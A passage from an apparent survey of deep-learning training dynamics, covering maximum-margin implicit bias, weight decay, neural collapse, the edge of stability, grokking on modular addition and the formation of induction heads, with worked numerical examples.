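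where ρ(t) stays bounded. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small learning rate. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) contrasts this with losses that have a finite minimum, such as the squared error, where the solution depends on the starting point.

Each example contributes to the weight update with a strength of about e^(−y(w·x)). If y(w·x) is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. As the outputs grow, nearly all of the update comes from the examples nearest the boundary, and what they add to the weights eventually becomes much larger than the initial weights.

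Convergence can be extremely slow. Take two positive examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), with the exponential loss e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂). Gradient flow follows

dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 2e^(−2w₂)

and if both weights start at zero, the solution is

w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½·ln(1 + 4t)

The maximum-margin solution needs w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1, so ŵ = (1, 0.5) and the ratio w₂/w₁ should approach 0.5.

| Time t | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Distance from boundary to nearest example |
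|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.653 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.65 | 0.839 |
| 10,000 | 0.000125 | 0.58 | 0.867 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 0.55 | 0.876 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.894 |

The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the ratio and its limit shrinks only like 0.69/ln t. The ratio would not reach 0.51 until about t = 10³⁰. Such slow convergence can change predictions. The maximum-margin classifier puts the new input (−1, 1.9) in the negative class, while the trained classifier still puts it in the positive class at t = 1,000,000 and does not switch until about t = 3 × 10¹¹. The theorem correctly describes the limit, but no run of realistic length would get close enough to that limit to classify this input the same way.

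Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, a case their theorem does not cover. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and validation images are images the network did not train on.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
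| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled even though the network made fewer mistakes. Larger weights make every output more extreme, so each remaining mistake adds more to the loss. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a worse classifier. But most of the improvement came before the training error reached zero, so the table is only weak evidence that a slowly growing margin helps.

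*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how the theorem can explain good performance on new data, because standard results guarantee low error for linear classifiers with a large margin. However, the guarantee depends on the size of the margin, and a model that fits random labels also moves towards the largest margin those labels allow, which may be tiny. A full explanation therefore also requires knowing why real data allow large margins.

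The bias also depends on the optimiser and the loss. On one small dataset, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, had not converged to the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs. They also cite a proof that losses whose tails shrink only polynomially do not lead to that direction.

### Margins in deep networks

Deep networks lack the simple geometry of a linear classifier, but many are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all their weights by a positive number c multiplies their output by c^L for some fixed L. In ReLU networks without biases, L is the number of layers, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind makes its output eight times larger without changing the predicted class.

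Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, make margins comparable by dividing the smallest value of y·f(x) in the training set by the weight norm raised to the power L. They prove that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. In the limit, the direction of the weights satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin. Only the maximum-margin solution satisfies these conditions in a linear classifier, but other solutions can satisfy them in a deep network, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the largest possible margin.

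The theorem covers gradient flow for ReLU networks, and gradient descent with small enough steps for smooth networks. Convergence can still be slow. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. So the first network was far from the largest margin it could have reached, long after it had fitted the data.

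### Weight decay and the meaning of a small norm

Weight decay adds an explicit preference for small weights. At each step, gradient descent with weight decay of strength λ computes

new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × gradient

which is the same as adding λ/2 times the squared norm to the loss. In the regression example, the part of the initial weights that the gradient cannot change now shrinks like e^(−λt). With λ = 0.1, both starting points lead to about (0.98, 1.96), close to the smallest-norm solution.

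Weight decay also makes the two-point classifier's weights converge to finite values. Soudry and colleagues note that the direction of these final weights approaches the maximum-margin direction as λ approaches zero, and Lyu and Li cite a similar result for homogeneous networks. For any fixed λ, however, the two directions generally differ. In the example, the final ratio w₂/w₁ is 0.61 for λ = 0.001 and 0.56 for λ = 0.000001, so even very weak decay leaves the ratio noticeably above the maximum-margin value of 0.5.

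Which solution has the smallest weight norm depends on how the network uses its weights. Suppose each coefficient in the regression example is the product of two weights, β = u·v, as in a diagonal linear network. The smallest value of u² + v² that produces β is 2|β|, which occurs when u and v are equal in magnitude. Minimising the weight norm then means minimising |β₁| + |β₂|, so the preferred solution to β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 is (0, 2.5), which ignores the first input, instead of (1, 2). In networks that learn modular addition, a preference for small weights can also influence the competition between memorising and generalising circuits.

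Noise can shrink weights without an explicit penalty. In the study of label noise described earlier, Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR10 without weight decay. They randomly changed between 5% and 20% of the labels each time the labels were used, which improved test accuracy by about 1.5%. The networks also stayed more accurate when the researchers removed a large share of their weights.

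### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, measured what happens in the last hidden layer when training continues after the training error has reached zero. They trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets with equal numbers of images in each class. As training went on, the representations moved towards a very regular arrangement:

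- The representations of all training images in a class drew closer to the class's mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, became nearly equal in length, and the angles between them became nearly equal.
- The output weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's decisions increasingly matched a simple rule: choose the class whose mean is nearest.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class means approached −1/(C − 1). The means are measured from their own average, so they add up to zero. If each has length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c, which is zero only if c = −1/(C − 1). Three class means therefore point 120 degrees apart, and for ten classes the cosine is −1/9. This arrangement makes the smallest angle between any two means as large as possible.

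A simplified model connects the collapse with small norms. Suppose training could place each image's representation anywhere, with a penalty on the squared norms of the representations and the output weights. For fixed output weights, the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss for several classes) is a convex function of the representation. Replacing each representation in a class with the class average therefore never raises the average loss, and it lowers the penalty unless the representations were already identical. So at the minimum, all images in a class have the same representation.

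In a real network, the earlier layers limit which representations are possible, and weight decay acts on weights rather than on representations. Papyan and colleagues used weight decay in their experiments, so their measurements don't separate the effect of weight decay from that of margin maximisation, which also favours widely separated classes.

Complete collapse would remove some of the semantic structure that a network learns earlier in training. In the linear network trained on four living things, the canary's representation stays closer to the salmon's than to the oak's. In a fully collapsed last layer, the mean for cats is as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks. Any remaining information about which classes are similar would have to be in earlier layers or in small deviations from the ideal arrangement.

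### Step size and curvature

The learning rate can also rule out solutions. In the two-weight network with x = 1, the sharpness at a solution is w₁² + w₂². Gradient flow from (0.1, 2) ends near (0.486, 2.056), where the sharpness is 4.46. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 cannot settle there, because the sharpness exceeds the stability threshold 2/η = 4. It overshoots the target several times, and each large error reduces the imbalance between the weights. It ends near (0.636, 1.573), where the sharpness is 2.88. Both solutions compute the same function here, but in a larger network different solutions can compute different functions.

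The sharpness of larger networks often rises to 2/η and then stays near it, as in the image network described earlier. Researchers call the rise progressive sharpening and the regime at the threshold the edge of stability. Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. Cohen and colleagues take it as an observed fact, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that earlier work assumed it without defining its mechanism.

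More is known about what happens at the threshold. On a bowl-shaped loss, the oscillations would keep growing. A real network escapes this because its curvature varies from place to place. Let w̄ be the average position of the oscillating weights, u the most sharply curved direction, x the current displacement along u, and S the sharpness. Then

gradient at (w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S

where L is the loss, and ∇L, S and its gradient ∇S are evaluated at w̄. The second term changes sign as the weights swing from one side to the other, so it averages out. The third term has the same sign on both sides, and gradient descent moves against it, towards lower sharpness. Larger oscillations therefore reduce the sharpness faster. Once it falls below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the sharpness can rise again. This feedback is called self-stabilisation, and Cohen and colleagues take its explanation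 from earlier work by Damian, Nichani and Lee.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives an example with only two weights:

loss = ½(y + x)·x² − ε(x + y)

For small ε, this is a valley along the y axis, and y is the sharpness at the bottom. Each step changes y by η(ε − ½x²). While x is small, y rises slowly. When y passes 2/η, x starts to oscillate with growing swings, which push y back down. y levels off when x² averages 2ε. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, y hovers around 6.67 and the typical size of x is about 0.14.

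### The central flow and its accuracy

The central flow describes the average path without following each swing:

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

The variance of the oscillations, σ², is zero while the sharpness is below 2/η, which leaves ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, if gradient flow would increase the sharpness further, σ² takes the value that holds it constant:

σ² = 2·(∇S · (−∇L)) / ‖∇S‖²

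This amounts to removing the part of each step that would increase the sharpness. When several directions reach the threshold, a matrix replaces σ². The learning rate η therefore sets the speed of training and separately limits training to regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η, so doubling η halves the maximum sharpness allowed.

Berthier derived the central flow as a limit in which the valley becomes very steep compared with the slope along it. The weights swing at every step, the feedback takes a number of steps proportional to 1/√ε, and movement along the valley takes a number proportional to 1/ε. With ε = 0.0001, the last two take roughly 100 and 10,000 steps. This derivation is more systematic than the original but is not a proof. It assumes that the limiting path stays in the stable region, and Berthier notes artificial examples where this fails.

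Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, using a subset of CIFAR10 and a sequence-sorting task. It generally stayed much closer to the real weights than gradient flow did, and it predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillations. Unlike gradient flow, it also generally matched the real network's outputs on individual examples. It was less accurate at larger learning rates, in networks with ReLU units, and often with cross-entropy loss.

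In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) compared the central flow with newer models, including their own rod flow, which tracks the midpoint of two successive sets of weights and the size of the swing between them. They trained three small networks on 5,000 CIFAR10 images, using all of them at every step. All these models followed the centre of the oscillation more than ten times as closely as gradient flow did. Rod flow was the most accurate on two networks, and the central flow was slightly better on the third. In a longer run, the error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold and roughly doubled when a third did, but both flows stayed more than ten times closer to the centre than gradient flow.

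They also derived versions for Adam, whose threshold applies to a curvature rescaled by each weight's step size. With common settings, these versions were about six to thirty times closer than the corresponding simple flow. None of these results covers training on small batches, the usual way to train large networks.

For language models, researchers have tested whether the edge of stability occurs, but not whether a flow predicts the whole path. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 787 million parameters. At saved checkpoints, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training. The simulations diverged at every learning rate because the loss curved downwards in some directions, although real training stayed stable. After they corrected for this, one simulation was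 stable at the learning rate used in training but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, which places the model close to the edge.

Most runs showed this pattern, but it disappeared when the learning rate or the batch size was small enough. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) also finds that the original edge disappears with small batches. But it reports that language models still train within a factor of two of the stability boundary under a definition of stability that accounts for random batches.

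### Norms, curvature and complexity

Researchers have not found one measure of complexity that deep networks always minimise. The solution with the smallest weight norm is (1, 2) in one architecture and (0, 2.5) in another. Sharpness is a poor measure of a function's complexity, because the two-weight network can compute the same function, f = x, with a sharpness of 2, 4.46 or any larger number. Singular learning theory uses another measure, based on how many nearby weights fit almost equally well.

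It is hard to characterise which solution gradient descent selects, even for deep linear networks. Soudry and colleagues describe a conjecture that gradient descent on a product of two matrices with the squared loss finds the solution whose singular values have the smallest sum. The conjecture assumes infinitesimally small initial weights and steps, and nobody had characterised the bias for ordinary initial weights and step sizes at the time. They also point out that a nonlinear network can have many maximum-margin solutions with the same weight norm, so some additional bias must determine which one training reaches.

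Researchers know even less about how limiting the curvature affects what a network learns. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot answer this because it treats the loss as a black box. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a small network on 10,000 photographs of cars and trucks, and split the run into two copies when the sharpness first reached 2/η. One copy kept the original learning rate while the other used half of it, which doubled its threshold so that it was no longer at the edge of stability. They compared the copies after equal amounts of training, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps.

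Staying at the edge sped up learning on mislabelled images and on images that the researchers had altered to be unusually far from the other class. It slowed learning on typical images and on those near the boundary between the classes. The altered images benefited because their combined gradient lined up with the most sharply curved direction. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers instead shifted the images by the same distance in random directions. With cross-entropy loss, only the mislabelled images benefited, because the other images' gradients shrank once the network classified those images confidently.

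The trade-off also appeared with other architectures and optimisers, but it weakened as the number of classes grew. The experiment mainly concerns which examples a network learns faster, not which features it uses. The closest evidence about features comes from a smaller controlled setting, where the network developed hidden units that were rarely active but had large values and fitted only the unusual examples.

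## How a network learns modular addition

Modular addition is a rare case in which researchers have worked out a trained network's complete decision process and also derived much of it from the equations of training. The task is to compute a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 6 gives 2. There are only p² possible input pairs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, without any information about the order of the numbers.

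### A million steps to generalise

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of this kind. Their best-known result concerns division mod 97, not addition. Trained on half of the possible equations, the network fitted them almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until step 100,000, and its accuracy there became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

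The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. When the network learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the table, using 1% less data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, the accuracies on training and unseen equations rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other changes to the procedure, but the network trained on division generalised without it. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y mod 97, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table.

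### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds mod 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. The method resembles reading a clock, where three hours after ten is one. For a frequency k, the network turns the number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and stores the angle as a cosine and a sine. The attention and hidden layers combine the two inputs using the identities

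cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

and the output weights turn the results into a score for each possible answer c:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies, and the table shows why for p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Average |
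|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.17 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.17 |

With frequency 1 alone, the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.62. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so averaging all three gives every wrong answer a score of −0.17. For p = 113, a single frequency would be nearly useless in practice, because the highest-scoring wrong answers would score 0.998.

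The transformer used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's actual scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten hidden directions that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. So the network depends on these directions, and the rest of its activity contributes little or slightly harms its performance.

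*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalises the algorithm to other mathematical groups, such as permutations. Multiplication mod p seemed to be an exception, because networks that had learned it appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of Fourier transform. Mod 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so 3 is 3¹ and 6 is 3³. Multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁴, or 4, the remainder when 18 is divided by 7. After relabelling the numbers by their exponents, the researchers again found a few clean frequencies. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that a network can't distinguish the two tasks, because its inputs are arbitrary symbols.

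### Progress before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. The restricted loss measures how well the network performs when only the five frequencies of the finished algorithm are kept in its scores. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures how well the rest of the scores fit the training data.

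| Epochs | Phase | Ordinary loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls on training data, stays high on test data | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat on both | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Falls sharply on test data | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the middle phase, the network increasingly relies on the five frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised. The rising excluded loss shows this change, which isn't visible in the accuracy curves. The jump in test accuracy comes later, while weight decay removes the memorising components. *A Toy Model of Universality* describes these components as noise that hampers the general algorithm.

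The measures are seriously limited in practice because researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies to keep, and Nanda and colleagues say they had no way to predict when the jump would occur.

### Deriving single frequencies from gradient flow

The reverse-engineered algorithm does not explain why training produces waves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived them for a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each hidden unit has a weight θ[j] for each input number, which it uses for both inputs, and a weight ξ[j] for each answer. With a quadratic activation, it adds

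ξ[c]·(θ[a] + θ[b])²

to the score of answer c. Any list of p weights is a constant plus a sum of waves, one for each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2. At frequency k, let the wave in θ be α·cos(2πkj/p + φ) and the wave in ξ be β·cos(2πkj/p + ψ). Random initial weights contain every frequency.

If the weights start very small, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability. Lowering the loss then amounts to increasing the gap between the right answer's score and the average score. This gap is a sum of contributions from individual units, so each unit initially learns independently of the others.

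Expanding the square gives θ[a]² + θ[b]² + 2θ[a]θ[b]. The first two terms depend on only one of the inputs, so they cancel over the full table. In the third, waves of different frequencies also cancel, and what is left of the unit's contribution is

(p²/2) × the sum of α²β·cos D over all frequencies, where D = 2φ − ψ

Gradient flow increases this sum, and each frequency follows its own equations:

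dα/dt = 2p·αβ·cos D and dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D

dφ/dt = −2p·β·sin D and dψ/dt = p·(α²/β)·sin D

Combining the last two gives dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β)·sin D. (He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the bracket, but their separate phase equations require a plus.) This drives D towards zero, so the output phase ψ becomes twice the input phase φ. The algorithm needs this alignment because each input contributes one φ and the output has to match their sum.

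The equations also explain why one frequency takes over each unit. The growth rates are products of amplitudes, so a frequency that gets ahead grows disproportionately faster, like the largest head in linear self-attention. The growth rates are also proportional to cos D, so alignment speeds growth, and the amplitudes shrink when D is more than 90 degrees from zero. If three frequencies start with equal amplitudes and with D at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, then by the time β has grown a hundredfold at the first, it has grown about ninefold at the second and not quite doubled at the third.

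He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the random initial weights are the tickets. They proved that when the starting amplitudes are equal, the best-aligned frequency comes to dominate with high probability. Kunin and colleagues instead predict that frequencies with larger coefficients come first. When every number has its own input unit, all frequencies are equally strong in the data, so only the random initial weights can separate them.

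### From single units to a right answer

An aligned unit still gives a poor answer by itself. Its contribution contains the useful term cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), two unwanted terms that depend on its phase, and a factor cos²(πk(a − b)/p) that multiplies all three. If many units share a frequency and their phases are evenly spread, the unwanted terms cancel. If every frequency is equally represented, the total score is proportional to

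−1 + p/2 for the right answer + p/4 for the answer 2a + p/4 for the answer 2b

with all answers taken mod p. For 3 + 6 mod 7, the right answer 2 scores 2.5, the answers 5 and 6 score 0.75, and the others score −1. The two false peaks come from the squared cosine. Increasing all the scores makes the network more confident in the right answer, but does not remove the false peaks.

He et al. checked these patterns in a network with 512 ReLU units that learned addition mod 23. Each unit ended with one main frequency and aligned phases, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies. The trained network's accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, or chance, with a linear or cubic function. This fits the theory, because only the even part of the activation function produces the product of the two inputs.

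The proofs assume a quadratic activation, training on the entire table, very small initial weights, and the early stage of learning. One theorem also assumes that each unit starts with a single frequency, and shows that the other frequencies stay negligible. For ReLU, He and colleagues proved that individual gradient steps leak some weight into multiples of the main frequency, roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the multiple. Quadratic units are also awkward in practice, because a few well-aligned ones can grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output.

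### The same features from the largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the same waves without tracking the network through training. They asked which network has the largest margin for a fixed weight norm, where the margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. They proved that every such network has one frequency per unit, aligned phases, and at least one unit for each frequency.

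A unit's average margin is a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of three amplitudes, two from the input weights and one from the output weights, and the norm limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. If the product is 1 when a unit puts all its weight on one frequency, splitting the weight equally between two frequencies multiplies each amplitude by 1/√2. Each product is then 0.354, and the total is 0.71. A unit therefore gets a larger margin for the same norm by using one frequency.

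This proof also requires the full table and at least 4(p − 1) quadratic units. It uses an unusual norm that adds up the cubes of the units' norms. Networks trained with a small penalty on this norm approached the predicted margin. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty, most units were nearly but not exactly single-frequency. The theorem identifies the best solution but does not prove that gradient descent finds it. The gradient-flow derivation helps address this gap. As He and colleagues point out, lowering the loss from very small weights is initially the same as raising the average margin.

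Neither argument explains why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention learn about p/2 frequencies, while one-layer transformers learn far fewer.

### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks can also learn different algorithms from the same data. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers to add mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention was constant. Both placed the numbers around circles. The first used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The second averaged the positions of the two inputs and used the direction of the midpoint, as if finding the right slice of a pizza. Its scores follow

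|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 3 + 6 mod 7, this distance is 0.22 at frequency 1, 0.90 at frequency 2 and 0.62 at frequency 3. If the two inputs lie on nearly opposite sides of a circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives little information about the answer, so the network needs other frequencies.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time and compared the network's scores with both formulas. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. With only its three main circles, that network reached 91.4% accuracy, while the Clock network reached 100% with three. Changing the network's width or attention strength could abruptly change which of the two algorithms it learned. Some networks ran several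 imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others didn't arrange the numbers in circles at all.

The squared cosine in He and colleagues' network has the same weakness on opposite inputs as the Pizza algorithm. Their derivation therefore explains a close relative of the Pizza algorithm, not the multiplication through attention in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Both decision processes use the same wave features, but nobody has derived the transformer's as fully.

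### Why generalisation comes late

The derivation assumes training on the full table, which leaves no unseen pairs, so it cannot show grokking. He and colleagues studied the delay experimentally, training with weight decay on 75% of the pairs mod 23. By the end of memorisation, test accuracy was already around 70%, but only because addition is symmetric: the network was right on test pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was in the training set and wrong on the rest. Each unit already had a leading frequency, mixed with many others. Weight decay then removed the others, and test accuracy rose. In this network, the memorising solution was a noisy version of the final one, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that the final frequencies played no part in memorisation.

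Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, treat memorisation and generalisation as competing circuits. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from a small weight norm. The memorising circuit forms quickly but is inefficient. Once both circuits exist, the network can lower its total loss, including the penalty from weight decay, by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

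They demonstrated this in a small model where each circuit's strength is the product of two weights, as in the two-weight network, so the initial weights control how fast the circuit grows. Grokking appeared when the generalising circuit grew more slowly than the memorising one but was more efficient. When the two grew equally fast, generalisation was not delayed, and when the generalising circuit was less efficient, it never took over.

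The theory also makes predictions about data. Memorising more pairs takes more weight, while the generalising circuit already handles new pairs. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorisation is more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this with transformers trained to add mod 113:

- **Efficiency.** Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm to produce the same scores as the dataset grew. Networks that had generalised did not.
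- **Ungrokking.** They trained networks on the full table and then continued on a small part of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed from near 100% to near zero. The size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as predicted.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits might end up sharing control. At least 6 of 200 runs showed a late rise to only partial accuracy, for example 83%.

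Ungrokking is the strongest evidence of these results, because the theory predicted both the collapse and that it would not depend on the strength of weight decay. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, because the theory allowed it but did not require it, and few runs showed it clearly. Varma and colleagues do not explain why the generalising circuit forms more slowly, and they acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay.

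In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. To explain such cases, they propose that the network first fits the training data lazily, using its initial features, and generalises later, when the features change.

They analysed this for a target that is the square of one weighted sum of d inputs. The hidden units compute h + (ε/2)h², so a small ε makes the quadratic target hard to learn with the initial kernel. The network needs on the order of d²/(2ε) examples if its features stay fixed, but only on the order of d if it learns them. For d = 100 and ε = 0.5, these are roughly 10,000 and 100 examples. With a training set between these sizes, a lazy network can fit its training data first and generalise only once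 it learns the relevant direction.

If this is right, changing how lazy the network is should change the delay. Multiplying the output by a larger constant lengthened the delay, and a small enough constant removed it. Kumar and colleagues report that changing this constant alone also removes grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes other ways to remove grokking, such as smaller initial weights or larger targets, and attributes it to poor initialisation.

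The two explanations are compatible. Laziness can explain the slow formation of useful features, which the efficiency theory takes as given. Efficiency can explain ungrokking, which is hard to attribute to laziness because the network already has the right features when it starts to lose them. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects the two mathematically by showing that training first converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift. Still, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation unclear. A falling norm cannot be the general cause if networks also grok while their norm rises.

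### Grokking outside small tables

*Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed a non-standard setup, which Varma and colleagues describe as very large initial weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that such weights make training lazy.

Language model pretraining leaves less room for such a delay. Much of the text is new to the model, so the training loss stays close to the loss on unseen text. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking is impossible with unlimited data for this reason. A model could still memorise frequently repeated examples of a narrow skill long before it learned the general rule. This would probably not be visible in the overall loss, and the experiments on modular addition do not establish how often it happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) still lists modular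 arithmetic among the results from toy models.

Varma and colleagues expect a less abrupt process in realistic settings. In modular addition, an inefficient group of circuits forms quickly and an efficient group forms slowly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably form at many different speeds.

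## How attention circuits form in language models

Researchers have worked out completely how a network does modular addition. They can rarely do this for a language model's decisions, but they can follow single circuits as they form. The circuit they have studied most closely continues repeated sequences, and it needs two attention heads in different layers.

An attention head combines information from different positions in a text. For each token, it computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query and the other's key. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first position gets a weight of 0.79. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values. In a model that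 predicts the next token, a position can't attend to later ones.

### The induction circuit

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the circuit that predicts B:

- A previous-token head in an earlier layer makes each position attend to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The position of B then also carries the information that A came before it.
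- An induction head in a later layer compares the current token with this copied information. The query at the second A matches the key at B, so the head attends to B and raises its score as the next token.

Once B appears again, the same circuit predicts C. A table of bigram frequencies can only reproduce pairs that were common in the training data, but this rule works for any A and B, including random tokens. The circuit normally needs two layers, because the position of B initially holds no information that A came before it.

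### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Their in-context learning score is the gap between the loss at the 500th token of a text and the loss at the 50th, which measures how much the extra context helps. In models with more than one layer, the gap was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training and rose to roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The gap stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was similar in models of very different sizes.

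Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for the large models covered only 1–2% of training. The training loss also had a small bump there, where it fell visibly faster. This was the only place where the loss curve was not convex. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Individual predictions changed as expected from the circuit. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

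To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of two. In the "smeared key" version, each head uses a mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys:

new key at position j = g·(key at j) + (1 − g)·(key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own g between 0 and 1. The key at B now contains information about A without an earlier head supplying it. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than they did without the change.

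In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments on their full-scale models and had only 15 checkpoints for some models. They also point out that models might learn to combine layers in general during the period when induction heads form, which would produce other mechanisms at the same time. The constant gap between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at later tokens is also ambiguous. The loss at the 50th token kept falling, so maintaining the gap may have required further mechanisms.

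### Why the parts form one after another

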